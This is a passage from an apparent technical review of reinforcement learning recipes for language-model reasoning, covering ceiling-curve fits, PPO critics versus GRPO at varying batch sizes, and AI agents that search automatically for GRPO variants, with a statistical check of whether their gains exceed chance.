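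The longer answers and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points but delayed the midpoint more than fourfold. Scout had a ceiling 10 points higher and passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks such as AIME while their scores on the held-out problems were still rising, so a run can fail to generalise without this showing in its fitted ceiling.

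The way Khatri and colleagues divided a batch into groups mattered less. With the total number of answers fixed, groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 answers had ceilings of 0.585, 0.610, 0.590 and 0.595. The spread slightly exceeds the 0.02 margin, but the ceilings don't rise or fall steadily with group size, which suggests that the true margin is wider.

The batch-size runs are also evidence against Cui and colleagues' proposal to use entropy to forecast scores. Entropy fell almost identically with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048, but the larger batches gave much better results on outside benchmarks throughout training.

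### How early the ceiling becomes visible

Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts by fitting the curve to the first part of a run, then continuing the training. The later scores closely matched the prediction. The fitted parameters show how much of each run's total gain was still to come.

| Run | End of fitted data (GPU-hours) | Share of gain by then | End of forecast (GPU-hours) | Share of gain by then |
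|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% |
| ScaleRL, batches of 2,048 | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% |

In each case the curve had to predict only the last 5% to 8% of the gain. The forecasts show that the recipe stays stable and levels off smoothly, which is useful to know before paying for 100,000 GPU-hours. But they are a weak test of whether a ceiling can be estimated from early data. At 4,000 GPU-hours, about where the tests on the simple recipe ended, a run with ScaleRL's parameters would have achieved only 70% of its gain. With a measurement every 100 steps and the first 1,500 GPU-hours excluded, the run would also have provided fewer than 20 points by then for fitting three parameters.

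The estimated ceiling also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. For the 100,000 GPU-hour run, the S-shaped curve gave a ceiling of 0.645 when fitted to data ending at 50,000 GPU-hours, whether the fit began at 0, 1,500 or 5,000. A power law of the form $A - D/C^B$, the usual choice for pretraining, gave 1.0 when the fit began at 1,500 and 0.74 when it began at 5,000. The run levelled off near 0.65, so the S-shaped curve was clearly better here. The two formulas become the same at high compute, but their estimates differed this much because most of the data came from before that point.

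Other researchers have met the same limits. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fits S-shaped curves to most of its runs, using the first 71% of the data on average. Unstable runs did not follow the curve, so it takes their highest score as the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) argues that a ceiling cannot be estimated reliably unless the run is long enough to level off. Only its smallest model, with 20 million parameters, had runs that determined the whole curve.

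### A straight line instead of a ceiling

Runs that stop before levelling off often fit a simpler rule, in which the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. Every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, with no ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses this form, and Meta reported the same pattern in the training scores of its model Muse Spark in April 2026.

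The straight line and the S-shaped curve are compatible over a limited range. On a logarithmic scale of compute, the slope of the S-shaped curve is $(A - R_0)\,B\,q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of the total gain already made. The product $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 at the midpoint and 0.19 when $q$ is 25% or 75%, so the middle half of the curve looks almost straight. When $q$ reaches 90%, the product is only 0.09 and the curve clearly bends.

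Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two rules, the straight line and the S-shaped curve. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and programming. They fitted both rules to the first 200 steps and then trained to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the mathematics run followed the straight line more closely, while the mixed run levelled off and followed the S-shaped curve more closely. Forecasts were more reliable for mathematics than for programming and planning.

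The ceilings Cheng and colleagues fitted show how little one can learn from an unfinished run. They measured compute in both GPU-hours and training steps, and a well-determined ceiling should hardly depend on which measure is used. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Training data | Test | Score at step 200 | Ceiling fitted on GPU-hours | Ceiling fitted on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
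| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics and programming | AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics and programming | LiveCodeBench | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |

The 100% ceilings are the highest value the fit allowed. In the last row, the room for improvement is 12 points by one measure of compute and 1 point by the other. One AIME ceiling is lower than the score the model had already reached. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as long-run limits.

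They also derive both rules from a simplified model in which training shifts probability between strategies the language model already has. In that model, each rule is an approximation that holds over a limited stretch of training. This explains why both fit the data well, but gives no reason to trust either far beyond it.

The straight line must eventually fail, because no score can exceed 100%. In the mixed run, each doubling of compute added about 6.6 points on AIME 2024. At that rate, the model would reach 100% with about 280 times the compute it had used by step 200. Research outside language models also suggests that such lines hold only over a limited range. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) studied agents in the game Craftax. Its fitted laws predicted results well at 10 to 100 times the compute, but no single straight line described the best achievable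 performance throughout training.

The value of an efficiency technique depends on whether scores follow a straight line or level off at a ceiling. On the straight line for the mixed run, a technique that halves the compute needed for any given score adds 6.6 points on AIME 2024 at every budget. On a curve with a ceiling, the gain shrinks as scores approach it. A laboratory that stops training well before the ceiling can therefore gain as much from an efficient recipe as from one with a higher ceiling.

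A fitted ceiling is specific to the model and problem set as well as the recipe. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) says the curves are most useful for choosing between algorithms on a given base model, and notes that the ScaleRL study did not examine the effects of different training data or how to choose the base model. The later work on pretraining suggests that the base model matters a great deal. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, models that predicted text better before reinforcement learning also scored higher after it. The correlation between pretraining loss and final score ranged from −0.93 to −0.99 and was strongest at the largest reinforcement learning budgets.

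## March 2025 to November 2026: when a critic is worth its cost

All the recipes that Khatri and colleagues compared use a group of answers to compute the baseline. Meanwhile, other researchers returned to PPO's critic, which most developers of reasoning models had dropped to save memory, but first had to find out why it failed on long answers.

### Why PPO collapsed

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary PPO. The model's answers soon got shorter, and it scored only 5.6% on AIME. They blamed starting the critic as a copy of a reward model and setting $\lambda$ to 0.95, two practices carried over from training on human preferences.

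A reward model is trained to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so a critic copied from it underestimates the reward early in an answer. This makes training favour stopping early. Suppose the critic's prediction is 0.4 too low at some point, and the error would shrink evenly to zero over the next 400 tokens. If the model stops there, its last token gets 0.4 of extra advantage. If it keeps writing, the prediction rises by 0.001 per token as the error shrinks, and with $\lambda = 0.95$ these rises add only about 0.02 to the next token's advantage.

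The choice of $\lambda$ also harmed the critic's training. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward hardly reaches early tokens, so over most of a long answer the critic learned from its own later predictions (bootstrapping).

Yuan and colleagues' repair, VC-PPO (Value-Calibrated PPO), trains the critic alone on answers from a fixed policy before policy training begins. It also sets $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic, so that the critic learns directly from the final reward, but allows a lower $\lambda$ for the policy to reduce noise. The table gives AIME scores with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens.

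| Method | Critic's $\lambda$ | Policy's $\lambda$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | | | 35.8% |

When both values are 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, and in these runs that setup did worse than GRPO. VC-PPO's lead there depended on some bootstrapping in the policy's advantages.

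### VAPO and its removal tests

A month later, many of the same ByteDance researchers extended the method. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, tied the policy's $\lambda$ to the length of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\,|y|}$$

With $\alpha$ set to 0.05, $\lambda$ is 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000, so the weights in the advantage fade over about 5% of the answer, whatever its length. VAPO also took the higher clip limit and token-level loss from DAPO, sampled 16 answers per problem instead of one, and added a small loss for imitating correct answers.

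VAPO scored 60.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for DAPO from the same base model, and three VAPO runs all peaked between 60% and 61%. The critic may not account for the whole lead, because VAPO also uses an imitation loss, which DAPO lacks, and scored 54% without it. The table shows the result of removing each change in turn.

| Change removed | Score | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Critic pretraining | 11% | 49 |
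| Separate $\lambda$ values | 33% | 27 |
| Length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45% | 15 |
| Higher upper clip limit | 46% | 14 |
| Token-level loss | 53% | 7 |
| Imitation loss | 54% | 6 |
| Several answers per problem | 55% | 5 |

The losses from removing each change add up to 123 points, but all the changes together gained only 55 points over plain PPO's 5%. The sum is larger because the changes depend on one another. Without critic pretraining, the answers collapse, and the other six changes together add only 6 points to plain PPO. If two changes are both needed to prevent a collapse, removing either one loses the entire gain, so adding up the losses counts that gain twice. Removal tests can therefore overstate the contributions of changes that depend on each other, just as they understate those of changes that overlap, as in ScaleRL.

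### One answer per problem

Critics became more attractive in 2026 as laboratories trained agents, models that work through many steps with tools. Some attempts take far longer than others, and GRPO can't use a group until its slowest attempt finishes. By then the policy may have changed several times. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAO, which samples one answer per problem and trains on it as soon as it arrives. SAO relies on a pretrained critic, which it updates twice for every policy update. It freezes the critic's attention layers for stability and skips tool output when computing advantages. Like IcePop, it drops tokens whose importance ratio is too high or too low.

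On AIME 2025, Qwen3-30B-A3B with a Python tool scored 84.2% with GRPO before training collapsed, 93.5% with GRPO and SAO's token filter, and 97.3% with SAO. The filter accounts for most of the improvement over GRPO. SAO's lead of about 4 points over filtered GRPO also appeared on three other mathematics benchmarks, and its lead was 2.8 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The quality of the baseline mattered a great deal, since the AIME score fell to 79.8% when Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards on each problem. They report that SAO was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

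SAO's pretrained critic isn't public. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method without a pretrained critic, using a 4-billion-parameter model. After 100 steps, it trailed GRPO by 9.9 points on mathematics and 6.0 on mathematics with a Python tool. After 500 steps, it was 1.7 points behind without the tool and 1.4 ahead with it. They then started training with groups of eight answers and switched to single answers once the critic could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This beat GRPO by 3.4 points without the tool and 2.8 with it.

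### Further repairs to the critic

Leaving truncated answers out of training can do more harm with a critic than with GRPO. Suppose half of the answers to a problem hit the length limit and earn nothing, and 60% of the finished ones are right. The average reward is 0.3. A critic trained on all the answers predicts 0.3, which gives finished answers an average advantage of +0.3 and encourages the model to finish. A critic trained only on finished answers predicts 0.6, so their average advantage is zero and the model is no longer encouraged to finish. When Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, filtered truncated answers from the updates to both the policy and the critic, nearly all answers eventually hit the limit. Their method filters them only from the policy's updates. It was the only one of the five methods they compared that stayed stable on all three tasks, though they show one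 run per method and task. VAPO was among the less stable methods, and it also collapsed in Hou and colleagues' asynchronous setting, so neither study reproduced the reliability its developers reported.

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) found that critics often predict rewards outside the possible range. Keeping predictions between 0 and 1 and using the final reward as the critic's target each stabilised training. Their recipe, with one answer per problem, matched or beat Dr. GRPO with 16 answers per problem when both used the same total number of answers. That comparison doesn't count the computation needed to train the critic.

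A critic can also use information that the policy must not have, such as the correct answer. This doesn't bias the gradient as long as the information doesn't depend on the token being evaluated. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, found that an ordinary critic beat the group average on one set of puzzles and did slightly worse on a program-reasoning task. A critic with extra information did best in all their experiments, most clearly on Sudoku, where its input included the solved grid.

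Two other projects try to reduce the computing resources that critics need. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses several small critics, each trained on its own share of the problems. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts the policy and the value estimates into one model. It is unrelated to the Qwen team's SAPO.

### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

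Most of these papers compared methods at a single batch size. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They used the same policy objective for PPO and GRPO, so that only the advantages differed. They counted one method as ahead only if its lead exceeded two standard errors.

They also varied how much PPO relied on its critic by setting $\alpha$ in VAPO's formula to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. At the first token of a long answer, these settings give the actual outcome a weight of about 0.005%, 14% and 51% respectively, and the critic's predictions make up the rest. The table gives average test scores for a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter agent that works in a computer terminal.

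| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | | 37.5% | 38.8% |
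| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO outperformed GRPO at small batch sizes. As batches grew, GRPO overtook the PPO version that bootstrapped heavily and caught up with the versions that bootstrapped less. Part of PPO's lead at four answers per update is probably because GRPO's groups had only two answers each, which make a poor baseline.

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of attempt length more cleanly on control tasks, where they could change it without changing the task. In Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole and balances it, GRPO needed 4 attempts per update to overtake heavily bootstrapped PPO when an attempt lasted 5 actions, 256 when it lasted 25, and 65,536 when it lasted 200. In the longest version of HalfCheetah, a harder task, lightly bootstrapped PPO was still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch size.

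### A trade-off between noise and direction

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely an update points along the true gradient $g$. They measure this by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when the directions match. For an average $\hat{g}_B$ over $B$ attempts, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat{g}_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Here $c$ is the cosine the method would reach with unlimited attempts, and $\nu$ is the variance of a single attempt's estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate. A larger batch reduces the effect of $\nu$ but can't raise the cosine above $c$. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic can lower both $\nu$ and $c$.

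Suppose GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$, heavily bootstrapped PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 200$, and lightly bootstrapped PPO has $c = 0.98$ and $\nu = 500$.

| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 1,200 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Setting the two formulas equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes heavily bootstrapped PPO:

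$$B^* = \frac{0.8^2 \times 1{,}000 - 1^2 \times 200}{1^2 - 0.8^2} \approx 1{,}220$$

Against lightly bootstrapped PPO, the same calculation puts the crossover at about 11,600. Both cosines are above 0.95 by then, so the methods would look tied in practice. Quadrupling both noise scales quadruples the crossover. This fits the results on longer tasks, where a single reward has to guide more actions. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's measured $\nu$ rose from 144 to 4,032 as attempts grew from 5 to 200 actions.

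The formula predicted the cosines measured in HalfCheetah with a median error of 0.003. But Wei and colleagues tested this explanation only on control tasks, and language-model training departs from its assumptions, for example by using rollouts from older policies.

### Cost and remaining doubts

Every terminal run had 200 updates, so runs with larger batches also used more compute. PPO with 128 attempts per update performed about as well as GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. PPO's estimate excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, but even with that included, PPO would use less than half as much compute as GRPO. At 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched PPO while using 18% to 29% less compute.

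Wei and colleagues trained each terminal agent only once, so their standard errors for this task measure variation between repeated tests but not between training runs. If training runs vary as much as Chaudhry's did, PPO's leads of 3 to 6 points are one to two standard errors each. Both versions of PPO led at both smaller batch sizes, which is somewhat stronger evidence. The PPO critics also had hidden information, including the tests that graded the terminal tasks. In mathematics, a critic without such information did about as well, but Wei and colleagues report no such check for the terminal agents. They used only one starting model for each of the two language-model tasks.

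SAO's lead fits these results, since Hou and colleagues trained on long tasks with 128 answers per update. VAPO's lead is harder to explain. It used 512 answers per update and bootstrapped more heavily than any version of PPO that Wei and colleagues tried. In their mathematics runs, GRPO had caught up with a version of PPO that bootstraps by 256 answers per update. Wei and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so VAPO's longer answers may explain the difference, but so may its larger model or other changes.

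The ranking of PPO and GRPO therefore depends on the task and on how many answers a laboratory can generate per update. Researchers presented dropping the critic as an improvement in 2024, and others presented restoring it as one in 2026. Both can be right about the conditions they tested, but adding the two gains together would overstate the field's progress.

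## 2026: AI agents search for new variants of GRPO

People designed GRPO and the variants that followed it. By 2026, AI agents could also propose a change to the algorithm, write the code, run the training and use the results to choose the next change. *Reinforcement Learning for and with Large Language Models* describes an earlier automated search that found DiscoPOP, a loss function for training on preferences. The newer searches looked for variants of GRPO. One was published with a score for every variant tried, including the failures, a record that the literature on human-designed variants lacks.

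### A search over 63 variants

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In each round, POISE picks three earlier algorithms to build on, based on their scores, their variety and an estimate of how well algorithms derived from them might perform. For each one, Gemini reads an archive of earlier code, results and written diagnoses, drafts several changes and ranks them. POISE then implements the top-ranked change, checks that the code matches the proposal, uses it to train a model and adds a diagnosis to the archive.

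Every run started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and used 5,000 problems from MATH, with eight answers per problem and the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The score was a weighted average of six mathematics benchmarks, with AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 weighted at 20% each and the other four at 15% each. The two AIME exams and AMC, an easier contest, used pass@32, and the rest used one attempt per problem. The same average guided the search and ranked the results, so none of the benchmarks independently tested the selected variants.

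GRPO scored 47.8. The best of the 63 variants, VM-AV-GRPO, scored 52.5, a gain of 4.6 points before rounding. Twenty-four variants beat GRPO, but only five did so by more than 2 points. The median variant scored 47.0, and more than half scored within 2 points of GRPO. Five scored more than 10 points below GRPO, and the worst scored 14.1.

The best score rose from 49.9 among GRPO's direct descendants to 50.9 by the third generation and 52.5 in the fourth. No later variant beat 52.5, but this does not clearly show that later generations gained less than earlier ones, because a long run without a record is normal after a high score, even if the quality of the proposals stays the same.

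### How high luck alone would reach

If none of the 63 variants differed from GRPO and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best variant would still appear to beat GRPO by about 4.7 points on average, almost exactly the reported gain. This is because the highest of 63 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected lead would be 2.3 points, and a lead of 4.6 or more would occur only about 2% of the time.

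Two points is a plausible figure. If ten of the 30 problems on each AIME exam have an even chance of being solved within 32 attempts, sampling alone gives the overall score a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Variation between training runs adds to that. The winner solved five more problems than GRPO on AIME 2025 and one more on AIME 2024, and those six problems account for 4.0 points of its 4.6-point lead. On the three largest benchmarks, its scores differed from GRPO's by −0.4, −0.1 and +1.2 points.

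As a further check, the last column below shows the average score expected at each rank for 63 equally good variants, assuming a true score of 47.0 (the median) and random variation with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Rank among the 63 variants | Reported score | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| 2 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 50.5 |
| 5 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| 10 | 49.0 | 49.1 |
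| 20 | 48.1 | 48.0 |
| 30 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| 50 | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| 63 | 14.1 | 42.3 |

The scores in the top half of the list look like what chance alone would produce. Those in the bottom half do not, so some changes did ruin training. Some of the successes may also be real, because real differences between variants would spread the scores too. If real differences accounted for half of the variance in the upper part of the list, we would expect the winner's true score to be near 49.7, about halfway between the median and its reported score. That would still be about 2 points above GRPO's.

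Xia and colleagues report no repeated runs that could show whether the winning variant outperforms GRPO. Training with each algorithm five more times would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 1.3 points and require less than a sixth of the training used in the search.

Luck may also explain part of a pattern that they took as support for their way of choosing parents. In 11 of 21 rounds, the highest-scoring parent chosen was not the one that led to the best descendant. For example, BN-GRPO scored only 44.2, but VM-AV-GRPO descended from it. A parent's low score can be partly bad luck that its descendants don't share, and picking the best of several descendants favors those with lucky scores.

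### Two of the discovered changes

The first large gain came with AV-GRPO, which scored 50.9. Its parent, BN-GRPO, divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as REINFORCE++ does. AV-GRPO instead uses what POISE called an analytic variance:

$$\sigma_{\text{analytic}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_i r_i^2 - \mu^2} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i - \mu)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward, and the expression on the right is the standard deviation that GRPO already uses. The normalisation found by the search is therefore the same as GRPO's, except for a minimum value that stops the divisor from getting too small. AV-GRPO also penalised bad formatting more strictly and used a smaller entropy bonus, so these changes or luck must account for most of its 3.1-point lead over GRPO.

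VM-AV-GRPO adds validity masking. When the reward covers both correctness and format, badly formatted answers can lower the group average so much that a wrong answer in the right format gets a positive advantage. Suppose a group contains two right answers with reward 1, three well-formatted wrong answers with reward 0 and three badly formatted answers with reward −1. The mean is −0.125, so the well-formatted wrong answers get a positive advantage. Validity masking computes the mean and standard deviation from the five well-formatted answers only, which raises the mean to 0.4 and makes the advantage of those wrong answers negative.

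| Answer | Reward | Advantage without masking | Advantage with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1.44 | +1.22 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 0 | +0.16 | −0.82 |
| Badly formatted | −1 | −1.12 | fixed penalty |

These figures leave out the method's smoothing of the mean and its length adjustment. Masking still penalises the answers it leaves out of the average, unlike DAPO's overlong filtering, the closest human design. A simpler remedy is to give every failed answer the same reward, whatever its format, so that none can score above the group average.

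The length adjustment divides the penalty for a well-formatted wrong answer by the answer's length relative to the average, within limits, so an answer twice as long as average gets half the penalty. A year earlier, Dr. GRPO, developed by human researchers, had removed a bias that also reduced the penalty for long wrong answers.

Xia and colleagues also used POISE to search for algorithms that shorten answers without losing accuracy. Four of ten variants produced shorter answers and scored higher than GRPO. The best, DACE-GRPO, cut the average length by 29% and scored 51.7. DACE-GRPO rewards brevity only in correct answers, and more strongly on problems the model usually solves. The score gain is open to the same doubts as the other gains, but the 29% cut in length is much less likely to be due to chance.

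### A large gain from a weak baseline

Another search began from the same model and found a gain far too large to be luck. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models each propose 500 changes to a GRPO program with a fixed training time. Accuracy on a MATH validation set rose from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student solution to the same task in a Stanford course reached 68.8%.

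The winning program, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed the importance ratio and clipping, kept the group average as a baseline and tuned the settings carefully. This made it close to REINFORCE, and the result agrees with Carrino and colleagues' finding that small runs may not need GRPO's clip. Much of the 21-point gain probably came from tuning. POISE kept the main settings fixed, so it could not have found gains from tuning them.

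The agents also proposed ideas that closely resembled papers from the previous three months, including a bonus for answers that differ from others in their group. Si and colleagues did not test whether any of the winning programs worked on other models or data.

### Winners retested

In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) ran their system for 300 rounds, starting with ideas from ten papers published after GRPO. The system trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each candidate algorithm, and ten candidates beat GRPO. When the researchers retested these ten on a 14-billion-parameter model, three were significantly better than GRPO in every area tested, including mathematics, programming and finance.

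Five of the algorithms were trained again on a larger model, where they beat GRPO by an average of 8.5, 7.2, 4.5, 1.8 and 1.6 points across five mathematics benchmarks. The new training run removes most of the luck in the first selection, so these results are the best evidence that such a search can find something useful. However, the baseline was weak. GRPO scored 20.0% on AIME 2024 and the best new algorithm scored 31.7%, while Cheng and colleagues had reached 33.1% with GRPO from the same base model, though with different data and settings.

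One of the discovered algorithms combines familiar parts in a way that may be new. It compares each answer with every other answer in its group, passes each difference in reward through the function tanh, and averages the results. With pass-or-fail rewards, this is RLOO's advantage multiplied by 0.76. The algorithm also uses different clipping limits for positive and negative advantages, and randomly drops the gradient of the most influential tokens, much as Clip-Cov does.

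In a third search, the gain disappeared on new problems. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovered, Not Designed*, ran five linked searches of 100 rounds each to improve GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model. The best relative gain was 32%, or 15 of 408 problems solved instead of about 11. When retrained at 3 billion parameters, the best candidate gained 6.6% on the problems used for selection. On 632 other problems, it solved 23.10%, compared with 23.26% for the unmodified algorithm. The searches differed only in their random seeds, and requiring a candidate to improve on at least two other seeds before it advanced did not prevent this failure.

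*LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searches over settings instead of formulas. Its agents watch a GRPO run, stop it, change several settings at once and continue from a saved model. Each strategy was chosen on validation problems and scored on separate test problems, which removes most of the selection bias. On four scientific and musical tasks, the agents beat a grid search by a relative 6% to 15%. On one of these, questions about research papers, the agents scored 42.6% and the grid search 39.0%. That lead is only slightly more than one standard error on 500 questions, but the agents also led on the other three tasks. The grid covered only the learning rate and the size of the LoRA update, so a wider one might have done better. The best sequence of settings differed from task to task, so the search may have to be repeated for each new dataset.

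### What cheap search does to fishing-out

Automated search resembles the random draws in Kortum's model. Suppose the true effects of small changes to GRPO have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, and an agent could measure them perfectly. The best of the first 63 changes would add about 2.3 points, and another 567 attempts would raise that by only 0.8 points. Agents can test hundreds of candidates quickly, so they could exhaust the useful small changes much sooner than people would. The gains would then shrink, but only for the kinds of changes that agents propose.

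Agents have so far proposed a narrow range of changes. In a separate search for new network designs, Xu and colleagues classed about 10% of the designs as novel and the rest as derived from published work or the system's own earlier results. Novel designs made up only 7% of those that beat the baseline. Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose better ideas for pretraining. The average idea improved but the best did not, and by the end 119 of 128 proposals were versions of the same two ideas.

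More capable agents also converged. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a 4-billion-parameter base model, public data and 32 GPUs. In 104 hours, the agents raised the model's average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the official instruction-tuned version. On a second set of tests that the agents never saw, their model scored 48.2 and the official version 47.9.

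The agents spent $2,400 to reach a score of about 60 and about $8,000 more to gain the last six points. All four had chosen the same main source of training data within the first hour, and during the last two days they mostly merged and refined closely related models. That early choice therefore explains part of the slowdown.

One agent did make a useful change to GRPO. Its model often repeated itself endlessly under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token and which the evaluation software used on most tasks. Ordinary GRPO samples tokens at random, so its rollouts rarely contained these loops and training could not discourage them. The agent switched a quarter of the rollouts to greedy decoding, and loops on its validation problems fell from 86 to 18. With both this change and a rebuilt set of training problems, the model's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3.

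The agents also measured selection bias by retesting 23 of their best models. Nineteen scored lower the second time, and the average score of all 23 fell by 0.4 points. This drop reflects only chance in the evaluation, because the agents did not repeat the training.

Different runs of the same agent can also stall at different levels. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) found that these gaps persisted even after considerable extra compute. Its method splits a run into several copies at intervals, gives each a fresh conversation but the same files, and continues from the best one. This raised the average normalised score on 13 tasks by 66% over a single run with equal compute. A fresh start was often enough to find further gains, so the original runs still had room to improve.

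*Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a similar case in pretraining. An automated search improved a small language model's training program by tuning a list of settings, then stopped making progress. When the agent revised the list and added new settings, results began improving again.

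## 2024 to 2026: whether the gains have become smaller

Measuring whether gains are shrinking requires comparing successive recipes on the same starting model, with the same tests and known training compute. To judge whether ideas are getting harder to find, we would also need to know how much research went into each step. For a few models, published results come close to holding the starting model and tests constant. However, most compute figures are rough reconstructions, and there is no good measure of the research effort behind each recipe. The recipes also use different training problems, so a better score may come from the data rather than the algorithm.

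### One small model in 2025

The cleanest series of results comes from He and colleagues, who tested JustRL and several other released models on nine mathematics benchmarks. All the models started from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model. The table gives each gain in percentage points and in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is accuracy. Log-odds give more weight to gains near 0% or 100%, so a rise from 90% to 93.1% counts the same as one from 50% to 60%. The last column shows how many of nine common types of technique each recipe uses.

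| Model | Date | Average score | Gain (points) | Gain (log-odds) | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | January 2025 | 37.65% | | | |
| DeepScaleR | February 2025 | 44.88% | 7.2 | 0.30 | 3 |
| ProRL, second version | August 2025 | 53.08% | 8.2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| JustRL | November 2025 | 54.87% | 1.8 | 0.07 | 1 |

The last gain is about a fifth of the one before it, whether measured in points or in log-odds, which adjust for headroom. The two measures give similar results because all four scores are fairly close to 50%, where log-odds rise almost in proportion to points. Gains also shrank on the other 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, Nemotron-1.5B, where QuestA added 7.1 points and JustRL another 0.5.

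Two things weaken this as evidence of a slowdown. First, JustRL was an attempt to match earlier recipes with fewer techniques, so a small gain in accuracy was a success. Second, the drop from 8.2 to 1.8 points could be chance. If repeated training runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in Chaudhry's experiment, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of 4.9 points, partly because both gains depend on ProRL's score. If that score was high by chance, it would raise the first gain and lower the second. The observed difference of 6.4 points is then 1.3 standard errors. Averages over nine benchmarks may vary less, and with a standard deviation of 1 point the difference would be 2.6 standard errors.

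### The compute behind each score

He et al. estimate a token budget for each recipe by multiplying the number of steps, problems per step, answers per problem and maximum context length. They double the result for recipes with dynamic sampling because they assume it discards half the answers. For JustRL, this gives 4,380 × 256 × 8 × 16,000, or about 144 billion tokens.

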